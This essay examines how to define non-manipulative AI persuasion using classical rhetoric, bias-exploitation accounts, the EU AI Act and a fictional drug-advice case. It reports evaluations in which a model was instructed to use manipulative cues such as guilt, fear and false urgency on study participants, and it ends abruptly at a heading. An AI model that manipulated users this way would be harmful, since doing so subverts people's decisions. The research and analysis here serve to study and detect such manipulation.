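# Classical rhetoric and the definition of non-manipulative AI persuasion

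## Why AI persuasion needs a definition, and what rhetoric is

Persuasion is any attempt to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Salespeople, barristers, doctors and parents all practise it, and conversational AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, now do too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that these systems are already better at it than expert humans in text conversations. Much of this influence is welcome, and the part that isn't is usually called manipulation. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers all use that word, but they don't agree on what it means.

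Rhetoric is the study and practice of persuasive speech. Greek teachers began to offer it as a skill in the fifth century BC, Roman teachers continued, and both argued at length over which ways of persuading an audience are honest. AI developers now use different distinctions from theirs. It is an open question whether the older distinctions are any better at separating honest persuasion from manipulation, and answering it first requires some definitions.

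### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Writers differ on what "persuasion" covers. Some include force and threats, while others reserve the word for honest argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes this range and uses the word for both fair and unfair influence, but not for coercion. Under that definition, a shop assistant who recommends the more expensive shoes is persuading the customer, whether the shoes are better or only earn the assistant a higher commission.

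Rational persuasion is persuasion by reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. For example, a mechanic shows a driver how little is left of a brake pad and recommends a new one. The driver can look at the pad, ask another garage or drive away. "Rational" describes the method, so rational persuasion can still lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good reasons persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, but nobody knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

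Coercion works by taking away a person's acceptable alternatives. If a manager tells an employee to work through the weekend or lose her job, the employee may still understand her situation perfectly well, because the threat doesn't interfere with her judgement.

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that most people think is wrong. For example, a mother who wants her son to cancel his holiday sighs that she will manage alone, as she always does, and he stays home out of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten such tactics that a person might try after reasons have failed, including nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration, and making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's. Whether even these tactics are manipulative depends on the details. Making the son feel guilty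 might not be manipulation if he were about to do something seriously immoral.

The definition of manipulation just given is mostly negative. It places manipulation between reason and force, with little further description. But dressing up for a job interview also falls between the two, as do health campaigns that show smokers photographs of diseased lungs without telling them anything new. If all such influence is manipulation, and manipulation is always wrong, then no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a radical conclusion that few would accept. The definition therefore needs a positive part, and philosophers have proposed several rival accounts, in which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or puts pressure on them.

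### Who needs the line, and what they need from it

A developer who writes rules for a model needs a definition of non-manipulative persuasion. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, OpenAI undertakes not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, Anthropic asks for a model that is helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. Such commitments are only as definite as their wording. A model has to apply its rules during a conversation, on any subject, without anyone to ask what they mean. If its rules don't define "manipulation", it may refuse to encourage anyone to do anything, or it may encourage people by whatever means work.

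An evaluator has a different job, which is to read what a model wrote and give it a score. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe how researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, do this. They chose eight manipulative cues, that is, tactics to look for in a model's messages:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
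- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second AI model read the conversations and marked each reply that contained a cue. To check this judge, the researchers collected 5,401 human annotations on 499 model replies. In conversations about public policy, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, when the researchers told it to use such tactics. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. Both percentages are only as good a measure of manipulation as the eight cues are.

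Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms. Process harm is the wrong done to people when someone subverts their capacity to reason, and they say manipulation always causes it. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change is bad for the person. Before a company releases a model, evaluators can reliably observe only the model's behaviour, so they need a definition based on the process rather than the outcome.

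Outcomes matter more to a regulator. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The 2023 draft of the article, which Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) quote in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, also required that the technique distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision". A court applying words like these would have to distinguish impairing a decision from informing it. The harm threshold doesn't help with this distinction, because a patient can be harmed by following honest advice.

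These jobs differ, but a definition that is to serve all of them has to meet three demands.

A definition has to classify the clear cases correctly. It should count the mechanic with the brake pad as acceptable and a salesman who invents a deadline as a manipulator. If it gets either wrong, there is little point in trying it on harder cases.

Someone other than its author must be able to apply the definition to a conversation. The evaluator's annotators, the judge model and the court all have to work from the transcript and whatever facts they can establish. A test that depends on the speaker's secret intentions is hard for them to apply to people and harder to apply to AI, since Gabriel and colleagues doubt that an AI assistant can literally intend someone to form a false belief. It also helps if the definition lets them label parts of a conversation separately, because a single label would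 hide a mix of rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two is "hard to sustain in practice" because they so often occur together. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

The definition must also permit useful persuasion. People seek out persuasion, and pay for it, when they want to lose weight or learn a skill, and Gabriel and colleagues expect that assistants could help users keep their daily behaviour in line with their long-term goals. A rule that allowed a model only to recite facts would avoid most accusations of manipulation, but it would also prevent a model acting as a running coach from saying "keep going".

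Meeting one of these demands can easily mean failing another. A checklist that flags every appeal to fear is simple to apply, but it also flags a doctor who truthfully warns a patient that untreated diabetes can cause blindness. The person using the checklist has to know something about diabetes to tell the doctor from a scaremonger.

### The rhetorical tradition

Public life in classical Athens depended on speeches. Citizens debated policy in the assembly, and the parties to a trial had to present their own cases, as the communication scholar Gary McCarron explains in a lecture on Plato. The sophists, travelling professional teachers such as Protagoras and Gorgias, met the demand for training. They taught many subjects, above all public speaking, and earned very large sums, according to Kahn's *Sophists* (1998). They shared no doctrine and founded no schools. Much of what survives about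 them comes from Plato, who was anxious to show that his teacher Socrates was not one of them, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) treats the familiar portrait of the sophists with caution.

Plato attacks rhetoric most fiercely in the *Gorgias*, where Socrates calls it a branch of flattery and, like cookery, a knack that only looks like an art (Perseids online text). In the *Phaedrus*, Plato is milder and sketches a philosophical rhetoric based on knowledge of the subject and of the listeners' souls.

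Aristotle, Plato's pupil, answered with a systematic account of rhetoric. His *Rhetoric* defines the art as the ability to see what could be persuasive in any given case, and he thought honest people needed it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), he held that even a speaker with exact knowledge cannot teach a mass audience the way one teaches a student, and must start from what the audience already believes.

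Isocrates, an Athenian contemporary of Plato who ran a famous school, believed that practice in speaking well on worthy subjects also trains people to think and live well. Cicero, the Roman advocate and statesman, thought an orator should be widely learned and able to teach, please and move an audience. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric at Rome in the first century AD, defined the perfect orator as a good man skilled in speaking.

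Aristotle's division of the means of persuasion outlasted most of the quarrels. A speech involves a speaker, a listener and a subject, and he found one source of persuasion in each:

- Character (*ethos*) is persuasion by making the speaker appear worthy of belief.
- Emotion (*pathos*) is persuasion by bringing the audience into an emotional state that affects its judgement.
- Argument (*logos*) is persuasion by proving, or seeming to prove, the point at issue.

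The ancients disagreed about what makes persuasion legitimate. Plato asked whether the speaker has knowledge and aims at the listener's good. Aristotle asked whether the speech addresses the matter in dispute, and admitted that rhetoric, like wealth, can be used for good or bad ends. Quintilian made goodness part of the definition of an orator. Protagoras offered to make the weaker argument the stronger, and Aristotle thought people were right to condemn him for it. Scholars still dispute whether Aristotle would have let a speaker with a good cause use manipulative or deceptive devices. Classical rhetoric therefore offers several tests of legitimate persuasion, which can lead to different judgments of the same speech.

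### Rosa and the blood-pressure drug

Philosophers of manipulation have long used the example of a patient and a drug to compare kinds of influence. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used it in their 1986 book on informed consent, which contains one of the earliest sustained discussions of manipulation. In their example, a doctor wants a patient to take a medically necessary drug. The doctor could convince him with reasons or coerce him. A third option, between these two, is to make it clear that a refusal will upset the doctor. The patient, intimidated and still unconvinced about the drug, then agrees for the sake of the relationship. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify this third option as manipulation.

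The case of Rosa puts an AI assistant in the doctor's place. Rosa and all the figures are fictional. She is 60, has high blood pressure and is undecided about a drug. Of 100 people like her, 10 have a stroke or heart attack within five years without the drug, and 8 do with it. The drug therefore prevents a stroke or heart attack in 2 people in 100. It doesn't change that outcome for the other 98, since 90 would have stayed well anyway and 8 have a stroke or heart attack despite taking it. The drug also makes some people dizzy and gives some swollen ankles.

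Rosa asks her AI assistant what she should do. The operator, the company that provides the assistant, has instructed it to encourage her to start the drug. In the base version of the case, the assistant gives her both figures, 10 in 100 without the drug and 8 in 100 with it, and describes the side effects. It tells her about the operator's instruction, then encourages her to start, arguing that a stroke can do lasting damage and that she can stop the drug, with her doctor's advice, if it makes her feel unwell.

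The assistant is persuading Rosa, since it is trying to change what she does, but it is not coercing her, because nothing happens to her if she declines. The persuasion is rational because she can check the figures with her doctor, weigh the side effects and discount the advice because of the instruction behind it. A definition under which the base version is classed as manipulative would get a clear case wrong and rule out a kind of help that many patients want.

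Rosa could reasonably take a daily pill for a 2-in-100 chance of avoiding a stroke or heart attack, or refuse it because she thinks the dizziness outweighs that benefit. Since either choice is sensible, we have to judge whether the assistant treated her fairly by how it spoke to her, not by which choice she made.

Even the base version involves emotion and character as well as an argument from figures. The word "stroke" may frighten a woman of 60, and she may trust an assistant that volunteers its own instructions. Each of the three can vary independently. The assistant could leave out the side effects, dwell on the stroke, or not mention the operator, and the drug would still spare the same 2 people in 100.

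## Definitions based on exploiting cognitive biases

Most current definitions of AI manipulation use psychology to describe the influence that lies between reason and force. People make many decisions using heuristics, mental shortcuts such as "buy the brand I've heard of". These save time but can also produce cognitive biases, which are systematic and predictable errors of judgement. For example, people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so a customer may pay to avoid a £50 surcharge but ignore a £50 discount. On the bias-exploitation account, persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by exploiting such heuristics and biases, or other psychological vulnerabilities.

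El-Sayed and colleagues wrote the version on which Google DeepMind's researchers base their tests. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone does, believes or prefers.
- It works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

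The words about misrepresentation are necessary. Suppose a dishonest mechanic shows a driver a worn brake pad from another car. The driver reasons that worn pads are dangerous, that this one came from her car, and that she should replace it. Her reasoning is fine and the mechanic has exploited no bias, but one of her premises is false. A definition that mentioned only biases would not count this as manipulation. The best versions of the account therefore combine a psychological test with a test of honesty.

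The best argument for the psychological test is that reasons give people some protection against error. Good evidence is usually easier to find for a true claim than for a false one, so a buyer who insists on evidence is less likely to buy a damp flat. An estate agent who shows her an overpriced flat first, so that the next one looks cheap, can sell her a damp flat as easily as a dry one. This tactic removes her protection even if the flat turns out to be dry, which explains why people resent being manipulated into choices that happen to suit them.

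El-Sayed and colleagues also give practical reasons to judge the process rather than the outcome. People agree more readily that it is wrong to make someone doubt her own sanity than they do about which outcomes are harmful. Counting calories, for instance, can help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. The process is also easier to control, since an outcome can have many causes besides the conversation. Finally, they expect that someone whose judgement has suffered will probably make worse choices, so preventing bad methods should also prevent many bad outcomes, a prediction that experiments can test.

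### The European Union's prohibition

The EU AI Act contains a similar hybrid. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if certain further conditions hold. Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that such techniques undermine a person's autonomy and typically "exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors". The guidelines treat deceptive techniques separately, as the use of false or misleading information to influence behaviour.

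Using such a technique is not enough to break the law. The European Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold before Article 5(1)(a) applies:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims at materially distorting people's behaviour, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
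- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contained many instances of them. A chatbot that merely gets a fact wrong may escape the ban if its provider has warned users about its limits and added safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters such as health or elections. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants courts and regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

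These two prohibitions have applied since February 2025. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026. By then, lawmakers had also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities first among the banned practices.

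The ban covers only cases of significant harm. A shopping assistant that invents a deadline to sell a £5 mug is manipulating its customer, but losing £5 is hardly significant harm. To judge whether a model's ordinary conversations are fair, a developer needs a test that also works when little is at stake.

### From psychological mechanisms to a checklist

To turn the account into such a test, researchers name the psychological mechanisms that make people easier to persuade, list the tactics that trigger each one, look for those tactics in a model's messages, and then measure how the messages affect people.

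El-Sayed and colleagues took the first two steps with a literature review and workshops with academics from several fields. They settled on six mechanisms, listed dozens of features that could contribute to them, and ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to damage the decision-making process. The table gives a few examples of each.

| Mechanism | Examples of tactics | Risk to the decision process |
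|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | claiming false expertise, posing as a human | higher |
| Manipulative strategies | threats, scapegoating, making people doubt their sense of reality | higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | using a human name, simulating feelings | intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | flattery, mirroring, claiming shared interests | intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | framing, default options, cherry-picking | intermediate |
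| Personalisation | adapting to a user's views, mood or personality | lower |

The ranking involves more than psychology. Personalisation can make a message much more effective, yet El-Sayed and colleagues rank it last. An assistant that recommends the train can give each traveller a reason that matters to her, such as speed if she is in a hurry or emissions if she worries about the climate. The same knowledge of a user becomes dangerous when a system uses it to frighten someone prone to anxiety.

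El-Sayed and colleagues suggested detecting the tactics by using a second model to label messages, either from a written definition and a few examples or after training on a larger set of labelled messages. Akbulut and colleagues later did this with the eight manipulative cues already listed, which they chose after consulting outside experts.

The definitions of some cues are narrower than those of others. An appeal to fear counts only if the model exaggerates a real danger or makes one up, so a doctor's accurate warning about diabetes would not count. A false promise counts only if the reward is highly unlikely to arrive. But an appeal to guilt counts whenever the model makes people feel that they have acted badly, whether or not they have. Raising doubts about news reports or official information also counts, with no exception for reports that are wrong. An evaluator has to find out how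 big the danger is before she can apply the fear definition. She can apply the guilt definition just by recognising the tactic, but she will then also flag a fair rebuke.

Akbulut and colleagues tested their automated judge in several ways. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by two to five academic experts. They then built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with two people labelling each reply. The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% on this test, but that understates how well it does on ordinary conversations, because the test left out the obvious negatives.

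Human readers also found the borderline replies difficult to classify. The researchers measured agreement on a small sample with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge model and −0.046 between the experts and lay readers, so experts and lay readers agreed no better than chance about which of these replies were manipulative. This is a serious problem for a definition that other people are supposed to apply, and a better judge model wouldn't solve it.

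### What the cues did to people

For the last step, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the United Kingdom, the United States or India). Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they compared two fictitious supplements.

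The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. About a third read static cards with no AI involved. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In the explicit condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants in all three conditions, including those who read the cards, saw a one-sided selection of arguments.

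Afterwards, participants gave their position again. The researchers counted a belief as reversed if someone who had started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. The table shows their counts as percentages.

| Outcome | Cards | AI, non-explicit | AI, explicit |
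|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Participants could also act on their views by signing a petition or giving part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the other domains, they could ask to see a financial adviser or invest their bonus, and consult a health adviser or pay for a trial of a supplement. The petitions, campaign groups and products were invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end. In finance, 52% of participants who had read the cards invested bonus money, compared with 60% in the non-explicit condition and 62% in the explicit one.

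In public policy, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the two AI conditions had statistically indistinguishable effects on beliefs and actions. The explicit condition strengthened more beliefs in finance, and both strengthened and reversed more in health, but it didn't lead significantly more people to act in either domain. The researchers didn't count cues in finance or health because they had validated their judge only on public policy, so these differences can't be traced to particular tactics.

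The results also varied by domain and country. In health, the model in the non-explicit condition strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on medical topics made it less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive there. The cards may also have been unusually persuasive in health because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Developers therefore can't assume that a test in one domain and country predicts a model's effect in another.

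Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned other people or cast doubt on their sources of information. These links are tentative, because the researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a participant's resistance may have led to the model's appeal to guilt.

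This weakens the prediction that preventing manipulative methods will prevent many bad outcomes, at least for these eight cues, and it means a developer can't estimate how persuasive a model will be by counting its cues. Neither point makes the cues acceptable. A forger whose cheque the bank rejects has still committed forgery, and a model that tries to shame a user into signing a petition has treated her badly even if she is only annoyed. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues would be better if it included attempts, because it covers only messages that are likely to influence someone and so excludes a guilt appeal that reliably backfires.

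The model's success without cues is more awkward for the account. In the non-explicit condition, more than nine in ten of its replies on public policy contained no cues, yet it reversed 46% of opposing beliefs, against 31% for the cards. It may simply have argued well, but it also argued for only one side, and none of the eight cues covers leaving out the other side's evidence. Cherry-picking is in El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list but not in the shorter one used for the experiment. The cue counts therefore can't show how much of this persuasion was fair.

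### When a shortcut is a good reason

A patient who follows her pharmacist's advice without reading the clinical trials and a tourist who picks a restaurant full of locals are both using heuristics, and both are probably choosing well. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves mention the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that in uncertain situations simple rules based on experience often lead to better decisions than long analysis.

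The philosopher Neil Levy makes a related argument about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. Critics say nudges bypass reasoning, but Levy replies that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a part of the mind suited to respond to it. For instance, when a company enrols new staff in its pension scheme by default, they may take the default as a recommendation, and a recommendation from someone who knows the scheme is some evidence that it is worth joining.

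If Gigerenzer and Levy are right, a message isn't manipulative just because it triggers a heuristic. El-Sayed and colleagues' category of "social conformity pressure" includes statements about what most other people do. But an assistant that truthfully tells a patient that most heart specialists would prescribe a drug gives her a good reason to consider taking it.

A defender of the account can reply that exploiting a shortcut requires triggering it where it will misfire, as a restaurant owner does when he fills his empty tables with friends. This is a good reply, and it fits the condition that manipulation must degrade a person's decision. However, a tourist who judges a restaurant by its crowd thinks the same way whether the diners are real customers or the owner's friends. Psychology explains why the trick works, but an inspector has to find out who is sitting at the tables to know that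 it is a trick.

Framing raises a different difficulty, because a speaker often can't avoid it. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to give one of these figures first, even if she gives both. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing a frame deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation disputes this with an analogy. A man on a packed subway train can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

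The subway case shows that a surgeon can't excuse a frame just by saying that she had to use some frame, but it doesn't show which one she should use. The two figures contain the same information, since each is 100 minus the other. If the surgeon states both, any remaining effect of their order is small compared with what the patient now knows about the operation, and calling her a manipulator for it would be excessive.

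Graphic warnings are another hard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of vividly showing the dangers of texting while driving, which doesn't seem obviously manipulative even if it teaches the viewer nothing new. But a film of a crash may move a driver more than a statistic would because vivid events come to mind more easily than numbers, so the film would count as manipulative under a strict reading of "exploiting heuristics".

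A defender can answer that the driver was underestimating the danger, so the film improves her decision. That seems right, but an equally vivid film about shark attacks could leave a swimmer far more frightened than the risk justifies. The two films rely on the same shortcut but differ in how dangerous their subjects are. As with the restaurant, the person judging the message needs to know about the subject as well as the audience.

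These replies keep the account from condemning harmless influence, but they rely on the condition that manipulation degrades a decision. That condition is of little use unless we already know what a good decision requires. An evaluator could measure decision quality by whether people end up with more accurate beliefs, or whether they have the information their choice depends on. Either standard would be sensible, but neither is based on a theory of cognitive bias.

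### Rosa's variant A: "a fifth"

In variant A of Rosa's case, the assistant changes only how it describes the drug's benefit. It says that the drug "cuts your risk by a fifth" but not that 10 in 100 people like her have a stroke or heart attack without the drug and 8 in 100 with it. The assistant still describes the side effects, tells her about the operator's instruction and encourages her to start.

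The new sentence is true. The risk falls from 10% to 8%, and that fall is a fifth of the original risk:

(10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2, or 20%

This is the relative reduction in risk. The absolute reduction is 10% − 8% = 2 percentage points, so the drug spares 2 people in 100. Rosa can't work out the absolute reduction from the relative one alone. A one-fifth cut spares 10 people in 100 if it lowers the risk from 50 in 100 to 40 in 100, but only 2 people in 100,000 if it lowers the risk from 10 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000.

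Someone who accepts the bias-exploitation account could object to this sentence. If Rosa hears "a fifth" and pictures 20 people in every 100 being saved, she overestimates the benefit tenfold. An assistant that chose the wording because it expected this mistake would be exploiting it, and El-Sayed and colleagues include both framing and cherry-picking in their list. But the sentence contains none of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, so their judge should pass it. A European court might call the sentence misleading, but it would also have to find that significant harm was likely, which is doubtful because the drug is useful and Rosa can stop taking it.

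The bias is also a poor explanation of what is wrong. Suppose Rosa is a retired statistician. She notices that a fifth of an unknown risk is an unknown amount, so she makes no mistake for the assistant to exploit. She still can't decide whether the drug is worth the dizziness, because the assistant withheld the figure she needs.

Suppose instead that Rosa's doctor has already told her that her risk is 10 in 100, and that the assistant knows this. She can work out that a fifth of 10 is 2, so the assistant has done her no serious wrong, even if the wording still makes the drug sound impressive. An evaluator reading the transcript of variant A should therefore ask whether Rosa knew her starting risk, which is easier to establish than how the words "a fifth" affected her thinking.

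## Aristotle's rule of relevance and the court it was made for

An evaluator can't judge the sentence "cuts your risk by a fifth" without knowing what Rosa is deciding and which facts her decision depends on. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* starts from a similar point. He complains mainly that earlier teachers of rhetoric taught speakers to win by talking about something other than the question before the court.

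### What the speaker finds and what the speaker makes

Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that a speaker's skill lies in seeing what could persuade, so a skilled speaker may still lose. He compares rhetoric to medicine, where a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. By this standard, the number of patients who agree to take a drug is a poor measure of how well an AI assistant advised them.

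Aristotle also thinks a speaker should be able to see what could persuade on the opposite side, in order to understand the facts and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He doesn't want anyone to argue both sides in practice, "for we must not make people believe what is wrong".

Aristotle then divides the means of persuasion into those a speaker finds and those a speaker makes. Witnesses, written contracts and evidence given under torture exist before anyone speaks, so the speaker only has to use them. Speakers make the rest through the character, emotion and argument in the speech. In Rosa's case, the speaker finds the figures of 10 in 100 and 8 in 100, and makes the argument that she can try the drug and stop if it makes her dizzy.

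This distinction is useful for checking an AI's messages, because a language model can make the two kinds of proof hard to tell apart. It writes a summary of a medical trial the same way it writes an argument, and it sometimes describes a trial that never took place. An Athenian litigant who relied on a contract had a document for the clerk to read out, but Rosa has only the assistant's claim that the figures exist. An evaluator should look up the found proofs before judging the argument the assistant built on them.

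### Speaking outside the subject

The rhetorical handbooks of Aristotle's day explained how to stir up prejudice, pity and anger in a jury. Aristotle objects that these feelings have nothing to do with the facts of the case, and that moving a judge to anger or envy is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. A litigant's only business is to show that something did or didn't happen. (Aristotle later teaches speakers how to arouse emotions, an apparent inconsistency that belongs with the discussion of emotion.)

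Aristotle thought this abuse was worse in the courts than in political debate. Citizens who vote on a policy are deciding their own affairs, so they don't put up with distractions. Jurors decide other people's affairs and listen partly for their own enjoyment, so they "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". Rosa is deciding her own affairs, so he would expect her to be on her guard. But she can notice an irrelevant remark only if she knows what is relevant, and she is asking the assistant because she isn't sure.

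"Speaking outside the subject" was also a term of Athenian law. Athens tried homicide in special courts. The most famous was the Areopagus, a council of former magistrates. *The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria* (Lanni 2000) describes these courts' rule against irrelevant statements. Speakers were not supposed to list their services to the city or attack an opponent's character, and a much later writer, Pollux, adds that they could not use introductions or appeals to emotion. Nobody knows how strictly the courts enforced the rule. The satirist Lucian, writing centuries afterwards, describes a herald who silenced anyone who broke it.

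Litigants sometimes bent the rule. One speaker before the Areopagus criticised his opponent's record as a soldier, then said that he could tell the court much more but that irrelevant material was unlawful there. Lanni finds only three passages in the six surviving homicide speeches that bring in good deeds or bad character in this way, though speakers also went on appealing for pity. Speakers in the ordinary jury courts used irrelevant material more freely. In one homicide case there, a prosecutor told the jury about the crimes of the defendant's three brothers.

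Relevance depends on the charge, as another of Lanni's cases illustrates. A man who had organised the training of a chorus was tried over a poisoning that happened during it. He complained that the prosecutors were slandering his public work when the law required them to keep to the homicide. Lanni thinks they were probably criticising how he had supervised the training. That would have been relevant because the court had to decide whether he was responsible for what happened under his supervision, though it would not have been if he had been charged with stabbing someone in the street.

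The ordinary courts may have had a weaker version of the rule. Aristotle reports in the *Athenian Constitution* that the parties to private cases swore to keep to the point at issue in their speeches. Lanni doubts the oath had much force, because no surviving speech from a private case mentions it. Even if the parties did swear it, someone still had to decide what the point at issue was.

Scholars disagree about how the Athenians did that. Lanni, in *The Role of the Complaint (Graphe/Enklema) in the Athenian Legal System*, compares three views of the written complaint that began a case. Gerhard Thür thinks that anything in the complaint or the defendant's answer counted as relevant, including personal attacks, because the other side had fair warning of it. Michael Gagarin thinks the accuser could use the complaint to define what counted as wrongdoing under a vague law. Edward Harris thinks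 the complaint had to follow the wording of the law closely, which would have left much less room for irrelevant matter. Lanni thinks the complaint didn't limit what people said in the ordinary courts at all. The evidence is thin, since only nine complaints survive in enough detail to compare with the laws behind them, and one of those comes from a comedy.

This dispute shows that whoever states the question controls what is relevant to it. Anyone who uses Aristotle's rule today therefore needs to write down the question before anyone judges the answers.

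### A test for each sentence

The standard behind Aristotle's complaint is that a hearer should reach a judgement on the question put to her, and not merely surrender to a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the *Rhetoric* calls this a minimal standard. It doesn't require the hearer to decide correctly, but her decision has to be about the matter she was asked to decide. An evaluator could apply it to a conversation in three steps:

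1. Write down the question that the person is deciding.
2. Take each sentence, suppose that it is true, and ask whether it would then give her a reason for or against one of the answers, either alone or together with the sentences around it.
3. If it would not, ask whether it still pushes her towards an answer. A sentence that pushes without giving a reason is outside the subject.

The third step exempts greetings, explanations and ordinary politeness. The table applies the test to sentences an assistant might write to Rosa, who is deciding whether to take the drug.

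| Sentence | Does it bear on her decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug makes some people dizzy." | Yes, it is a reason against | passes |
| "The company behind this service asked me to encourage you." | Yes, it affects how far to trust the advice | passes |
| "Shall I explain what blood pressure is first?" | No, but it favours neither answer | passes |
| "I'd be so disappointed if you said no." | No, and it pushes her to agree | fails |
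| "It's usually difficult people who refuse this drug." | No, and it pushes her to agree | fails |
| "The drug cuts your risk by a fifth." | Yes, it is a reason in favour | passes |

This test handles guilt better than Akbulut and colleagues' checklist, which also flags fair rebukes. Suppose a user asks whether to back out of helping a friend move house. "She has turned down other help because you promised" may well make him feel guilty, but it passes because it is also a good reason to keep his promise. The assistant's disappointment gives Rosa no reason to take a drug, so an appeal to it fails. An evaluator can tell the two appeals apart by knowing what each person is deciding, without a theory of how guilt affects the mind.

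The last row of the table shows a serious weakness in the test. "Cuts your risk by a fifth" passes because it is relevant, although Rosa can't use it without knowing her starting risk. The test checks only what an assistant includes in a message, so it can't detect omissions. It can't detect lies either, because the second step assumes that each sentence is true. "The pharmacy will run out on Friday" is relevant to when Rosa should decide, so it would pass even if the assistant had invented the deadline, unless the evaluator also checked the facts.

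Rosa's question is also much more open than a criminal charge. Her daughter's wedding next month matters a great deal if she is afraid of being dizzy there, even though it has nothing to do with blood pressure. Only Rosa can tell the assistant this, so it often has to ask what she cares about before it can judge what is relevant. It also mustn't restate the question to suit its own case. If it replaces "Should I take this drug?" with "Do you want to avoid a stroke?", the dizziness no longer seems relevant, and Rosa may not notice that the question has changed.

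### Rapp and Dow on what the standard requires

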